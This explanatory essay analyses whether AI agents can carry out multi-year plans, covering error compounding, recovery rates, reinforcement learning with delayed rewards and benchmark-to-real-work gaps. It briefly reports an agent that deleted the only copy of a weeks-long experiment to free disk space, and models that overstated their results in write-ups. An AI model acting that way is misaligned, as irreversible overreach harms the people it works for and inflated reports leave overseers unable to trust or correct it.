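In this model, catching and repairing nine failures out of ten has the same effect as making the horizon ten times longer. The table shows the effect of repairs, assuming each one comes in time and restores the plan completely.

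| Share of failures repaired | Success on a 300-hour plan | Success on a 2,000-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| Half | 7% | Practically zero |
| Nine in ten | 60% | 3% |
| 99 in 100 | 95% | 71% |

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data, which found that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Hamilton's formula raises t/h to a power, k, before calculating the success rate. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and lower values mean that the risk falls over time. For AI agents k is about 0.6, which would give the 300-hour plan a 10% chance instead of 0.6%. For humans it is about 0.37, so a person with the same forty-hour horizon would have a 23% chance. The lower k for humans might mean that people are better at correcting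 earlier mistakes, but it could also come from combining results from people of different ability.

Splitting a plan into short tasks can lower its chance of success when the failure rate falls over time. If an agent really becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task, a new agent starts without that advantage. Suppose k is 0.6 and eight agents each do 37.5 hours of the 300-hour plan. Each succeeds about 51% of the time, and all eight succeed only about 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for one agent doing everything. But the falling rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks in METR's collection, as Ord pointed out in 2025. In that case, agents would gain nothing from continuing, and splitting the work would do no harm.

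Splitting a plan into short tasks helps because each piece can be checked before the next one starts. If a perfect test follows each of the eight pieces, and a new agent redoes any piece that fails, the whole plan succeeds after about 16 attempts on average. If the test passes one in ten of the bad pieces, the chance that all eight are sound is just under half. These figures assume that earlier failures don't change a new attempt's chance of success, which was not true of many of METR's tasks. Even so, checking explains how the Bun translation could succeed. With a forty-hour horizon, Ord's original formula would give 6,000 hours of work a 2^(−150) chance of success, or about 1 in 10^45.

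### Errors that lead to more errors

The mathematical models so far assume that failures are unrelated, but one mistake may make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with an exercise that required no planning. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

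If a model's accuracy at each step stayed constant, 99% accuracy would give it an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and 99.9% would give it an even chance of completing 693. A small improvement at each step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. In the experiment, though, accuracy fell as the models went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, including the larger models.

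The effect disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They stayed equally accurate even when all their earlier answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons in this way, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go and get the right total at least 80% of the time. Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well on the exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

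Mistakes still came in clusters in later tests on more realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. In software, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference probably arises because hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout. But real work also differs from the adding exercise, where Sinha and colleagues could mark each new addition as right even if the total was already wrong. An agent that has misunderstood why a program fails will go on to change the wrong file, however carefully it reasons about the change.

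How agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on their environment. In the software runs, agents missed 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages helped them correct course. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven. Using another AI as a checker does not yet fully solve the problem either, since the best general-purpose model that Rahman and colleagues tried found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs. A small model they trained for the purpose did better, and using it to pick the best of several attempts raised success on one set of computer tasks from 82% to 90%.

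Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents repair their own mistakes while using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors, or about half, typically within two or three steps. Newer models fixed a larger share. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, fixed 66%. Many of these errors were slips such as typing in the wrong box, so the rates can't be put directly into Ord's formula, but these 2025 models were still some way short of fixing nine in ten errors.

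Fixing only some of the errors did not help much. Agents that fixed all their errors completed the task 60% of the time, while those that fixed some completed it 18% of the time, slightly less often than those that fixed none (21%). Runs with many errors may simply have been on harder tasks, but the result is consistent with the idea that one serious mistake can be enough to make a run fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a further worry that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for them to find without outside help. If that is right, the share of failures that agents repair may not rise as quickly as their general ability.

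### Which mistakes come to light in time

An agent can rescue a plan only if it notices and repairs the mistake before the damage becomes permanent. Software tasks usually allow plenty of time for this. In the supplier plan, the time available varies widely from one mistake to another.

| Mistake | First evidence | Last good chance to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong sum in the budget case | Within days, if someone checks it | The budget meeting |
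| Records lost in the transfer | Within days, if someone compares the totals | The day the old supplier deletes its copies |
| No notice to the old supplier | The day after the deadline | The deadline |
| New managers not persuaded | Perhaps only when they stop the plan | Their first budget round |
| The wrong supplier | Hints from the trial, but nothing clear before month 30 | Signing the contract |

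The first two are much like software errors, and an agent that checks its work can catch nearly all of them. The missed deadline is easy to notice, but only once it is too late, so the agent has to prevent it with a reminder. Regular conversations might reveal that the new managers are unhappy, if they say so. The wrong choice of supplier is the worst case, because the evidence arrives long after the organisation has committed.

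This affects how to read the 60% in the table of repair rates. An agent might repair nine mistakes in ten in the supplier plan and still have a poor chance of success if the one it fails to repair is usually the choice of supplier. A better spreadsheet checker would raise the repair rate without making the plan much safer. Delaying the commitment would help more, for instance by signing for one year instead of three or by keeping the old supplier for part of the work. These arrangements cost money, but they give the agent time to act on what it learns.

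Agents can also cause permanent damage while solving an ordinary problem. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent building software ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The software worked, and the run counted as a success. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all, and three-quarters of them were irreversible. A check on the finished work would not reveal such damage, so a chain of tasks could pass every check and still lose something that a later task needs.

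### What the notes have to carry

No single agent session will cover the whole three-year supplier plan. One session may write the budget case and another may deal with the complaints a year later, perhaps using a newer model. Information about the earlier work has to reach the later session through the organisation's people and files, or through notes. In the Bun translation, the guide and the table of memory rules supplied this kind of information to dozens of agents at once. They worked well because the rules stayed the same for all 11 days and covered most of the information an agent needed about the other files.

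In the same project, an agent translating the code that stores long file names did not have the correct value for one setting, so it put in 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The later phase never did, so the new version could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects exceeded the limit. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but nobody had the job of acting on it. In a plan that takes years, a promise such as "ask for the discount again after the first year" needs a date and someone responsible for it.

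Notes can also preserve mistakes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) finds signs that when agents save lessons from past work to use in later tasks, errors in old lessons reappear in new ones. Its remedy is to keep records of what happened and draw fresh guidance from them for each task, without saving the guidance. Agents that worked this way succeeded more often on new tasks, and at a lower cost.

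The same habit would help with the supplier plan. If an agent records only that one company is "too expensive", a later agent is less likely to consider it again. A better note would give the price, the date and what the price included, so that if the chosen supplier raised its prices in the second year, the agent could see that the rejected company was now cheaper. Notes about decisions should also include the reasons and what would justify changing course. When the new management asks why the organisation is leaving a supplier that seemed adequate, the agent will need to explain what was wrong with it and which faults still matter.

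Some useful knowledge is unlikely to get into the notes. For example, the finance director may have approved the plan only as a favour to a colleague who has since left. The minutes would probably record only that the director agreed, but someone who was at the meeting might remember the director's hesitation and speak to them before the next budget round.

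## Can an AI learn to plan over years when results come so late?

A manager who has changed suppliers before can draw on that experience when deciding at month 12 whether to give the old supplier notice. AI agents gain much of their practical experience through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score (the reward) for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before high scores. A coding task can produce a score within minutes or hours, but the supplier plan produces no clear score before month 30.

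### How agents learn from checkable tasks

A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then set it tasks that a program can mark. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes the simplest kind of reward: 1 if the agent achieves the goal, 0 if it doesn't, and nothing along the way. In one popular method, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a round of training works roughly like this:

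1. The agent makes several separate attempts at the same task, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The training software compares each score with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusts the model so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and the actions in the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the round. This happens more often on long tasks. By Ord's revised formula, an agent with a forty-hour horizon has a 10% chance of completing a 300-hour task, so all eight attempts would fail 43% of the time.

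The method also gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent makes one excellent decision and two hundred ordinary ones, it becomes more likely to repeat them all, and it takes many more attempts to identify the one that mattered.

### What the wait costs

When results come late, an AI completes fewer attempts and has fewer chances to apply what it learned from them. Suppose a task takes an agent four hours and a developer runs 1,000 copies at once. They complete 6,000 attempts a day in six rounds, and the model learns from each round before starting the next. Over three years, that makes about 6,570 rounds. If the 1,000 copies worked on a three-year plan instead, they would produce 1,000 results in the same period, but all from a single round. Running more copies would make the lessons from that round more reliable, but the next round would still take another three years,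 and ten rounds would take 30. The developer could start a new batch every month and get monthly results from the fourth year on, but each batch would start without the results of the batches from the previous three years.

An AI may also learn very little from a long attempt relative to the work involved. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord points out that a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. A model learning to predict text can get around three bits from each token (a word or piece of a word). An agent working on a task of an hour or two might write a million tokens before it gets its single bit, so Ord puts the difference per token at roughly a millionfold. Ord also cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who calculated that an agent training on month-long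 projects would get one bit per month of work.

These figures are upper limits on the amount of information and don't measure how useful it is. As Ord acknowledges, knowing whether a plan worked may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, and scores for partial success could supply more than one bit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related work by Ord, adds that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

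The second cost is harder credit assignment. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how much extra experience it requires. Each adjustment to a model contains some noise from the task itself and some from crediting the wrong actions. They showed that the second kind grows in proportion to

h + 1/h − 2

where h is roughly the number of steps over which training spreads the credit for a reward. If h is 1, all the credit goes to the latest action and this noise disappears. If h is large, doubling it roughly doubles the noise, and the model needs about twice as much experience to make up for it.

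Hilton and colleagues tested this on a model that labels handwritten digits. The model received feedback on each label immediately, but the training method also spread the credit over earlier labels, as though the reward might have been delayed. For values of h up to 256, the number of labels the model needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with h. That is fairly encouraging, since the number could have risen much faster. But a label in this exercise had no effect on which digit came next, whereas in the supplier plan a badly designed trial affects the choice of supplier, the contract and every complaint that follows.

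Finally, the world may have changed by the time the result arrives. In month 36, the agent learns whether a choice was good given the prices and managers of three years earlier. By then, the developer would probably have retired the model that made the choice, since time horizons double ten times in 36 months at the latest growth rate. Its successor could study the record, but might not have made the same decisions.

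### How discounting shrinks distant rewards

Many training methods also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a reward three years (1,095 days) away keeps only 0.99^1,095, or about 0.00002, of its value. The table applies this to the £200,000 that the change of supplier would save if it worked, treating the saving as a single payment after three years.

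| Discount factor per day | Value at the start of £200,000 in three years |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | About £3 |
| 0.999 | About £67,000 |
| 0.9994 | About £104,000 |
| 1 | £200,000 |

An agent trained with the first factor would have almost no reason to begin. Keeping half the value requires a factor of about 0.9994.

Developers can choose a factor that high, or avoid discounting altogether, so discounting does not by itself stop an agent from learning to care about distant results. But doing either brings back the problem of assigning credit. Hilton and colleagues link discounting to this problem by setting the discount factor to 1 − 2/(h + 1). A factor of 0.99 per day corresponds to an h of 199 days, and 0.9994 to about 3,300 days, so raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.9994 makes the noise from misplaced credit about 17 times larger.

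### The 2020 forecast

Cotra built a forecast of AI progress around this problem, years before joining the debate about METR's horizons. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. The formula multiplies three quantities:

training computation = F × H × N

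F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, and N is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, which rises with the size of the model. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more computation.

Cotra thought H could be anything from one second to several years, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty in the forecast. With feedback in under 17 minutes, the middle estimate was about 10^31 arithmetic operations. With the longest range of feedback times, which went up to 32 years, it was about 10^38, or ten million times more. The argument for a long H was that people's ability to learn new skills quickly came from evolution, and natural selection may have needed whole generations, each lasting months or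 years, to separate better learners from worse ones.

The answer also depended on how many of the necessary skills have slow feedback. In one version, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training goes to the skills with the fastest feedback, the same share of what remains goes to the next fastest, and so on. The average feedback time is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

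Developers have so far made a lot of progress with fast feedback. AI Futures Project guesses in *Beyond the Last Horizon* that next-word prediction made up perhaps 90% of training in 2025, and short coding problems and essays most of the rest, because nobody can have an AI practise founding a company a billion times a day. Yet Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that by July 2026 AI systems were completing programming tasks that take people a week, so agents did not need a week-long H to do such tasks.

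This favours the lower end of Cotra's range, but only for some kinds of work. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on easy-to-check software tasks are about 20 times longer than on METR's collection of tasks, which suggests that quick checking still matters a lot. Computing power also contributed to the surprise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow each year.

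An Epoch researcher later concluded, in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, that the time feedback takes to arrive is not a practical guide to training costs. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. That difference might make running a company 100 million times more expensive to learn. But someone learning to run a company gets much of the feedback sooner, from customers, colleagues and monthly accounts. Nobody knows how to divide the job into its quick and slow parts, or how much each part matters.

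### Rewarding early signs of success

Developers can try to use that quicker feedback by rewarding early indicators. For the supplier plan, these might include the number of faults in the trial or the new managers' approval. A more general approach is to train a second model to estimate the value of each position, like the V in receding-horizon planning. If the estimate falls from £120,000 at month 12 to £90,000 at month 18, the agent can learn from the £30,000 loss straight away, but how well it learns depends on how accurate the estimates are.

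In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested how well current scores predict final results in eight strategy games. They took pairs of positions, had computer players play each one to the end many times, and kept the pairs whose average results clearly differed. The position with the higher score led to the worse result in between 8% (backgammon) and 68% (Othello) of these pairs, so in Othello, choosing the lower-scoring position would have been the better rule.

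Most of the study was about Freeciv, a free game in which players found cities, develop technology and fight or negotiate over hundreds of turns. The score pointed the wrong way in 26% of pairs overall, but in 55% of those from the first tenth of the game and 8% of those from the last tenth. Its correlation with the final score also fell from 0.81 in 60-turn games to 0.12 in 80-turn games, though there were only ten games of each length.

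General-purpose language models, including GPT-6 Astra, picked the better position in 77 to 82% of ordinary pairs but only 26 to 34% of the misleading pairs. If 26% of pairs are misleading, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 70% of the time overall, slightly less than the 74% from always choosing the position with the higher score. Warning the models that scores can mislead barely helped.

Liu and colleagues then used replays to train a better judge. Their software saved a position, played it to the end up to eight times, and averaged the final scores. A small language model trained on 10,800 pairs, labelled with replays and the agent's own games, judged 77.5% of new misleading pairs correctly. In a separate comparison, a judge trained on actual results got 61% right, while one trained on a stronger model's opinions about the same pairs, those of GPT-5.6 Sol, got 39%.

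The judge also helped train an agent to play. Training began with 20 turns left in the game, then with 40, 80 and finally all 120. At the 80-turn stage, rewarding the agent based on the judge's assessments raised its average final score by 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for rewarding only the final result and 0.83 for rewarding the current score.

Over the full game, most of this advantage disappeared. The agent trained on the best combination of rewards scored 23.35, compared with 23.29 for training on the current score, 23.21 for training on the final result alone, and 21.30 for training on the judge alone. All four scores were about three times the model's 7.38 before training, so training on even rather poor signals helped a lot. The judge's estimates were weakest early in the game, when the result was furthest away and a planner needs them most. Between turns 10 and 29, their correlation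 with the final score was only about 0.1.

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it written goals and lessons. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on another version of Freeciv. Every six turns, one part of the system reviewed progress and set goals with deadlines, such as researching the alphabet within seven turns. It planned city building separately from defence, so that an approaching army did not stop work on a marketplace.

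SAGA averaged 60.7 points over ten games, compared with 47.8 for the best of five other systems. Scores varied so much that chance could explain its lead over the two strongest rivals. It built more than twice as much as any rival, which is better evidence that it kept investing in slow projects. Without the six-turn reviews, it kept abandoning research halfway through, so its technology fell by 56% and its score by 26%, although its army stayed the same size.

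After each game, the system also wrote an account of which decisions had caused the result and used it to prepare for the next one. Over five games on the same map, its score rose from 57 to 90. Two rival systems with the same feature improved more, from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80, while another fell from 23 to 17. Learning from five games takes far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning does, but five supplier changes carried out one after another would take 15 years.

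An agent could copy the six-turn reviews more easily. For example, it could aim to have three written offers by June, then check whether it had them. Such goals would keep the plan moving, but even if the agent met them all, the organisation could still be switching to the wrong supplier.

### Learning from other people's plans

Human records already contain the results of millions of plans, so an agent does not have to wait for its own. A model can learn how supplier changes tend to go, including some that took decades, from business histories, court cases and old project files. In *KLong*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for very long tasks partly from records. They collected thousands of records of long tasks, split them into pieces for the model to imitate, and then used reinforcement learning in stages. An automated process built around research papers produced these records,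 so they cover work that takes far less time than a supplier change.

Records are probably the best source of estimates for the decision at month 12, but companies write more about their successes than about projects they dropped, and someone who knows the outcome may describe a lucky choice as a wise one. A record also shows only what happened with the supplier the company chose. Ord argues that it is easier for models learning from human work to approach human ability than to exceed it. Approaching human ability would still be enough for many plans, since ordinary managers change suppliers successfully.

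### Practising in a simulator

A simulator can skip the waiting. If an agent did the supplier plan's 300 hours of human work in 30 hours, it could complete about 290 simulated plans in a year, one after another, instead of one real plan every three years. It could also return to month 12 and try the other choice, as in the Freeciv replays. Cotra expected that training on tasks lasting years would need this kind of speed and very little human involvement, because people cannot answer questions at a thousand times their normal pace.

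The simulator then has to include people, such as a finance director who objects for believable reasons and a supplier who behaves well during the trial and badly afterwards. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good ways to check whether simulated environments work correctly, but have done much less to study how closely those environments resemble the real world. An agent trained in a poor simulator could learn ways of persuading the simulated finance director that would not work on a real one.

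The Freeciv judge's results suggest that such training can be fragile. Under different rules for the same game, its accuracy on misleading pairs fell from 77.5% to 59%, leaving about a third of its advantage over guessing. The two tests also used different positions, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop. In simulated companies, including the 500-day one in CEO-BENCH, researchers can at least vary the market and check whether an agent still performs well.

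### Carrying skills over from shorter tasks

An agent may not need to practise long plans if short ones teach the same skills. Cotra gives the example of arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can add numbers longer than any it has seen. The team battle game Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes to play, but OpenAI's system learned to beat strong players with a feedback horizon of about two minutes. Its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy. In *Reasoning Cache*, language models that alternated reasoning with summarising could reason for about ten times as long as they had in training.

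A tenfold increase would take an agent from 40 hours of work to 400, more than the 300 the supplier plan needs. But the extra length in that study came from more reasoning about the same problem, with no years of waiting in between. Writing a clear budget case takes much the same skill in a two-week project as in a three-year one, but a two-week project never tests whether an agent can tell in month 12 which supplier will still be reliable in month 30.

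Developers could try to teach that skill backwards, as in the Freeciv training. They could hand agents real supplier changes that were already 28 months old and see the results within a few months. Other agents could take over at month 24 or month 18 and learn from how the estimated value changed over the next six months. With enough organisations at different stages, this could happen in parallel and take much less than three years. The estimate for month 12 would depend on the one for month 18, which would depend on the one for month 24, so an error in a late estimate could affect all the earlier ones.

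## Do gains on quickly checked tasks carry over to work that is slow or hard to judge?

Agents have improved fastest where feedback is quick. Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no similar speed-up on another measure, in which models work without outside tools, but it had only about a year of older results for comparison. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

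The change of supplier consists largely of work that is slow or hard to judge. If the gains stopped at software and mathematics, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be of little use for predicting when an agent could manage the plan. In 2026, METR, several AI companies and a few independent researchers tested agents on this kind of work, and the results were very mixed.

### Designing tests and rating arguments

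METR included some judgement tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could take over AI research, so they chose work that such research needs. In one task, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had included a similar exercise, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, among the five tasks in its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

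Designing an evaluation is an example of a judgement task. A program can confirm that the test runs, but only someone with experience of many such tests can judge whether the results would mean anything. Even that person may be wrong, and may not find out until other people use the test.

METR describes the designs from models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The bar must be lower than being useful to METR, since none of the designs achieved that. It is presumably closer to a minimum standard for competent work.

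This is clear progress, but two labels are not enough to calculate a doubling time. The next step, producing work that METR would use, might take a few months or several years. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The work that researchers hand over

AI companies can also look at how agents perform on tasks that their staff want done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

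OpenAI had explained its approach in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The results are less precise than METR's because nobody timed a person doing the same work and the classifier can misjudge both length and success. But the tasks are real, and a request from a busy colleague is usually much vaguer than a benchmark's instructions.

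Agents often needed help to finish the longer tasks. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher might do this because the agent lacks some background or is about to spend hours on the wrong problem. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the agents mostly worked on parts of projects that someone else had chosen.

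*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Programs can test this code fairly easily by checking whether its output is right and measuring its speed. The training-run checks, which involve deciding whether something odd in a run matters, seem to need more judgement, yet agents did far better on them. Ease of checking is clearly not the only thing that affects how hard a task is for an agent. The amount of code the agent must understand and the number of other parts of the system a change can break probably matter too.

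Other employers have also found that agents fall short of their staff. Epoch AI tried six models on work its own employees do, and none met the standard it expects of them. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Agents can still be very useful without replacing anyone. In November, METR concluded that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, with people still choosing the problems and catching the mistakes.

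### How large is the gap?

To support the claim that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate agents' abilities, Naam estimated the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google and compared it with the horizon predicted from benchmarks.

Naam put the benchmark 80% horizon for the strongest models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam took the Google estimate from the model card (a technical description published with a model) for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the companies' models with predictions for those same models. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

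Critics have raised several objections, and Naam replies to some of them in an addendum. One is that the benchmark figures are estimates. Naam estimated the 26.7-hour horizon, which METR did not measure, by converting a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an equivalent METR horizon. The index combines results from many benchmarks. An error in the conversion would change every ratio. The ratios also depend on the choice of model, and are about four times larger for the strongest models than for the companies' own.

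The 50% horizon allows a rough comparison that does not use the index. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which typically take about 2.8 hours. If the success rate falls with length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks (a slope of 0.81), the agents' 50% horizon on this work is about 2 hours 20 minutes. The forty hours reported for the leading agents on METR's tasks is about 17 times longer, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times.

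Another objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for a fix to a problem that has no fix. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 15 of every 100 tasks are impossible at every task length. To succeed on 80 of the 100, an agent must complete 80 of the other 85, or 94%. With GPT-5's slope, that makes the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter than if every task were possible, and the 50% horizon only about a third shorter. If more than 20 in 100 were impossible, even an agent that completed every possible task would have no 80% horizon, because it could not reach 80% success at any length.

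Naam's largest ratios are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tasks were impossible, but if 15% were, OpenAI's ratio of 133 would fall to about 24. METR's tasks probably include few impossible ones, because people completed most of them. However, real jobs include noticing when a request makes no sense and saying so, and an agent that works on an impossible request for two hours has wasted that time.

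Critics also point out that people hand over harder tasks as models improve. OpenAI's September post supports this, since its researchers delegated higher-level and longer work as the year went on. A three-hour task in October may have been harder than a three-hour task in March. If so, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Even without adjusting for difficulty, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the 50% horizon became about 3.6 times longer, again using GPT-5's slope. If the later figure describes October, the horizon doubled every four months or slightly faster, which is close to METR's pace.

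This weakens the claim that performance on real work is falling further behind, but it does not contradict Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly. Agents may have become able to finish more of the long tasks while still failing many short ones, either through carelessness or because those tasks were impossible. Selection can also make agents look better than they are, because a sensible researcher won't give them tasks they would probably ruin. Naam is right that forecasters should not apply METR's hours directly to real jobs, but is much less convincing about the size of the gap and whether it is growing.

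### Choosing experiments

The strongest results in favour of carry-over come from a test of research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a model. The aim was to test whether a model could decide what to try, separately from whether it could write the code.

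They therefore split the work between two agents. The tested model was the "Researcher", which described experiments in words and was not allowed to run code for them. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments and reported the results, and the Researcher then designed the next one. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

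The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, then did the Researcher's job with the same Coder and the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard.

The study measured how much computing a model needed to match a person's result. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 20 hours of experiments and the model reaches it after 10, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much on average. The estimate of its efficiency is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled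 about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Measured by their final scores alone, the leading models improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout the period from 2023 to 2026. Recent models have mostly got better at reaching a good result quickly. That is valuable when experiments are expensive, but the slower trend is the relevant one for someone who cares only about the quality of the final choice.

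Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments, yet it only just passed METR's bar for designing evaluations, and Anthropic thought it was nowhere near replacing its researchers. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, the problem is already chosen and the Researcher sees a score for each solution it submits, so it can soon tell when an idea is poor. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback. A model designing an evaluation for METR has to decide what is worth measuring, and it gets no running score for that decision.

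Inventing a new method also proved much harder than improving a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

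The models also overstated what they had achieved when they wrote up their work. Epoch could correct these accounts because it had the actual results. In the supplier plan, the managers would have to rely heavily on the agent's own reports until month 30. If the agent exaggerated slightly every month, a bad plan could continue through three budget rounds without anyone intending it.

### Freelance projects

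TasteVal and the company data come from AI research. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a much wider range of work. The researchers collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork, who supplied the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work they had handed in. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and a few had taken more than 100.

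Agents received the instructions and files and produced their own versions. Trained reviewers compared each version with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they returned to overall judgements. The reviewers agreed more than 94% of the time.

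When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, more than 16 times the earlier best. It reported about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects include architectural drawings and animations, which no program can mark the way it marks code, so agents have clearly improved at some kinds of work that people have to judge.

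The best agent still failed on more than half of the projects, most of which take a person less than a working week. A perfect score is probably too high a standard, since a second freelancer would not always have matched the first one either. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as the other two models, although all three came out within a few months of one another.

The method used for OpenAI's internal tasks can turn these scores into rough horizons. The table uses the median time of 11.5 hours for every freelance project and GPT-5's slope throughout, so its figures are good only for a broad comparison.

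| Work | Agent | Success rate | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | GPT-6 Astra and other leading agents | 50% at about a working week | 40 hours |
| OpenAI staff's tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI's internal agents | 46% | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Freelance projects | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 7 hours 30 minutes |

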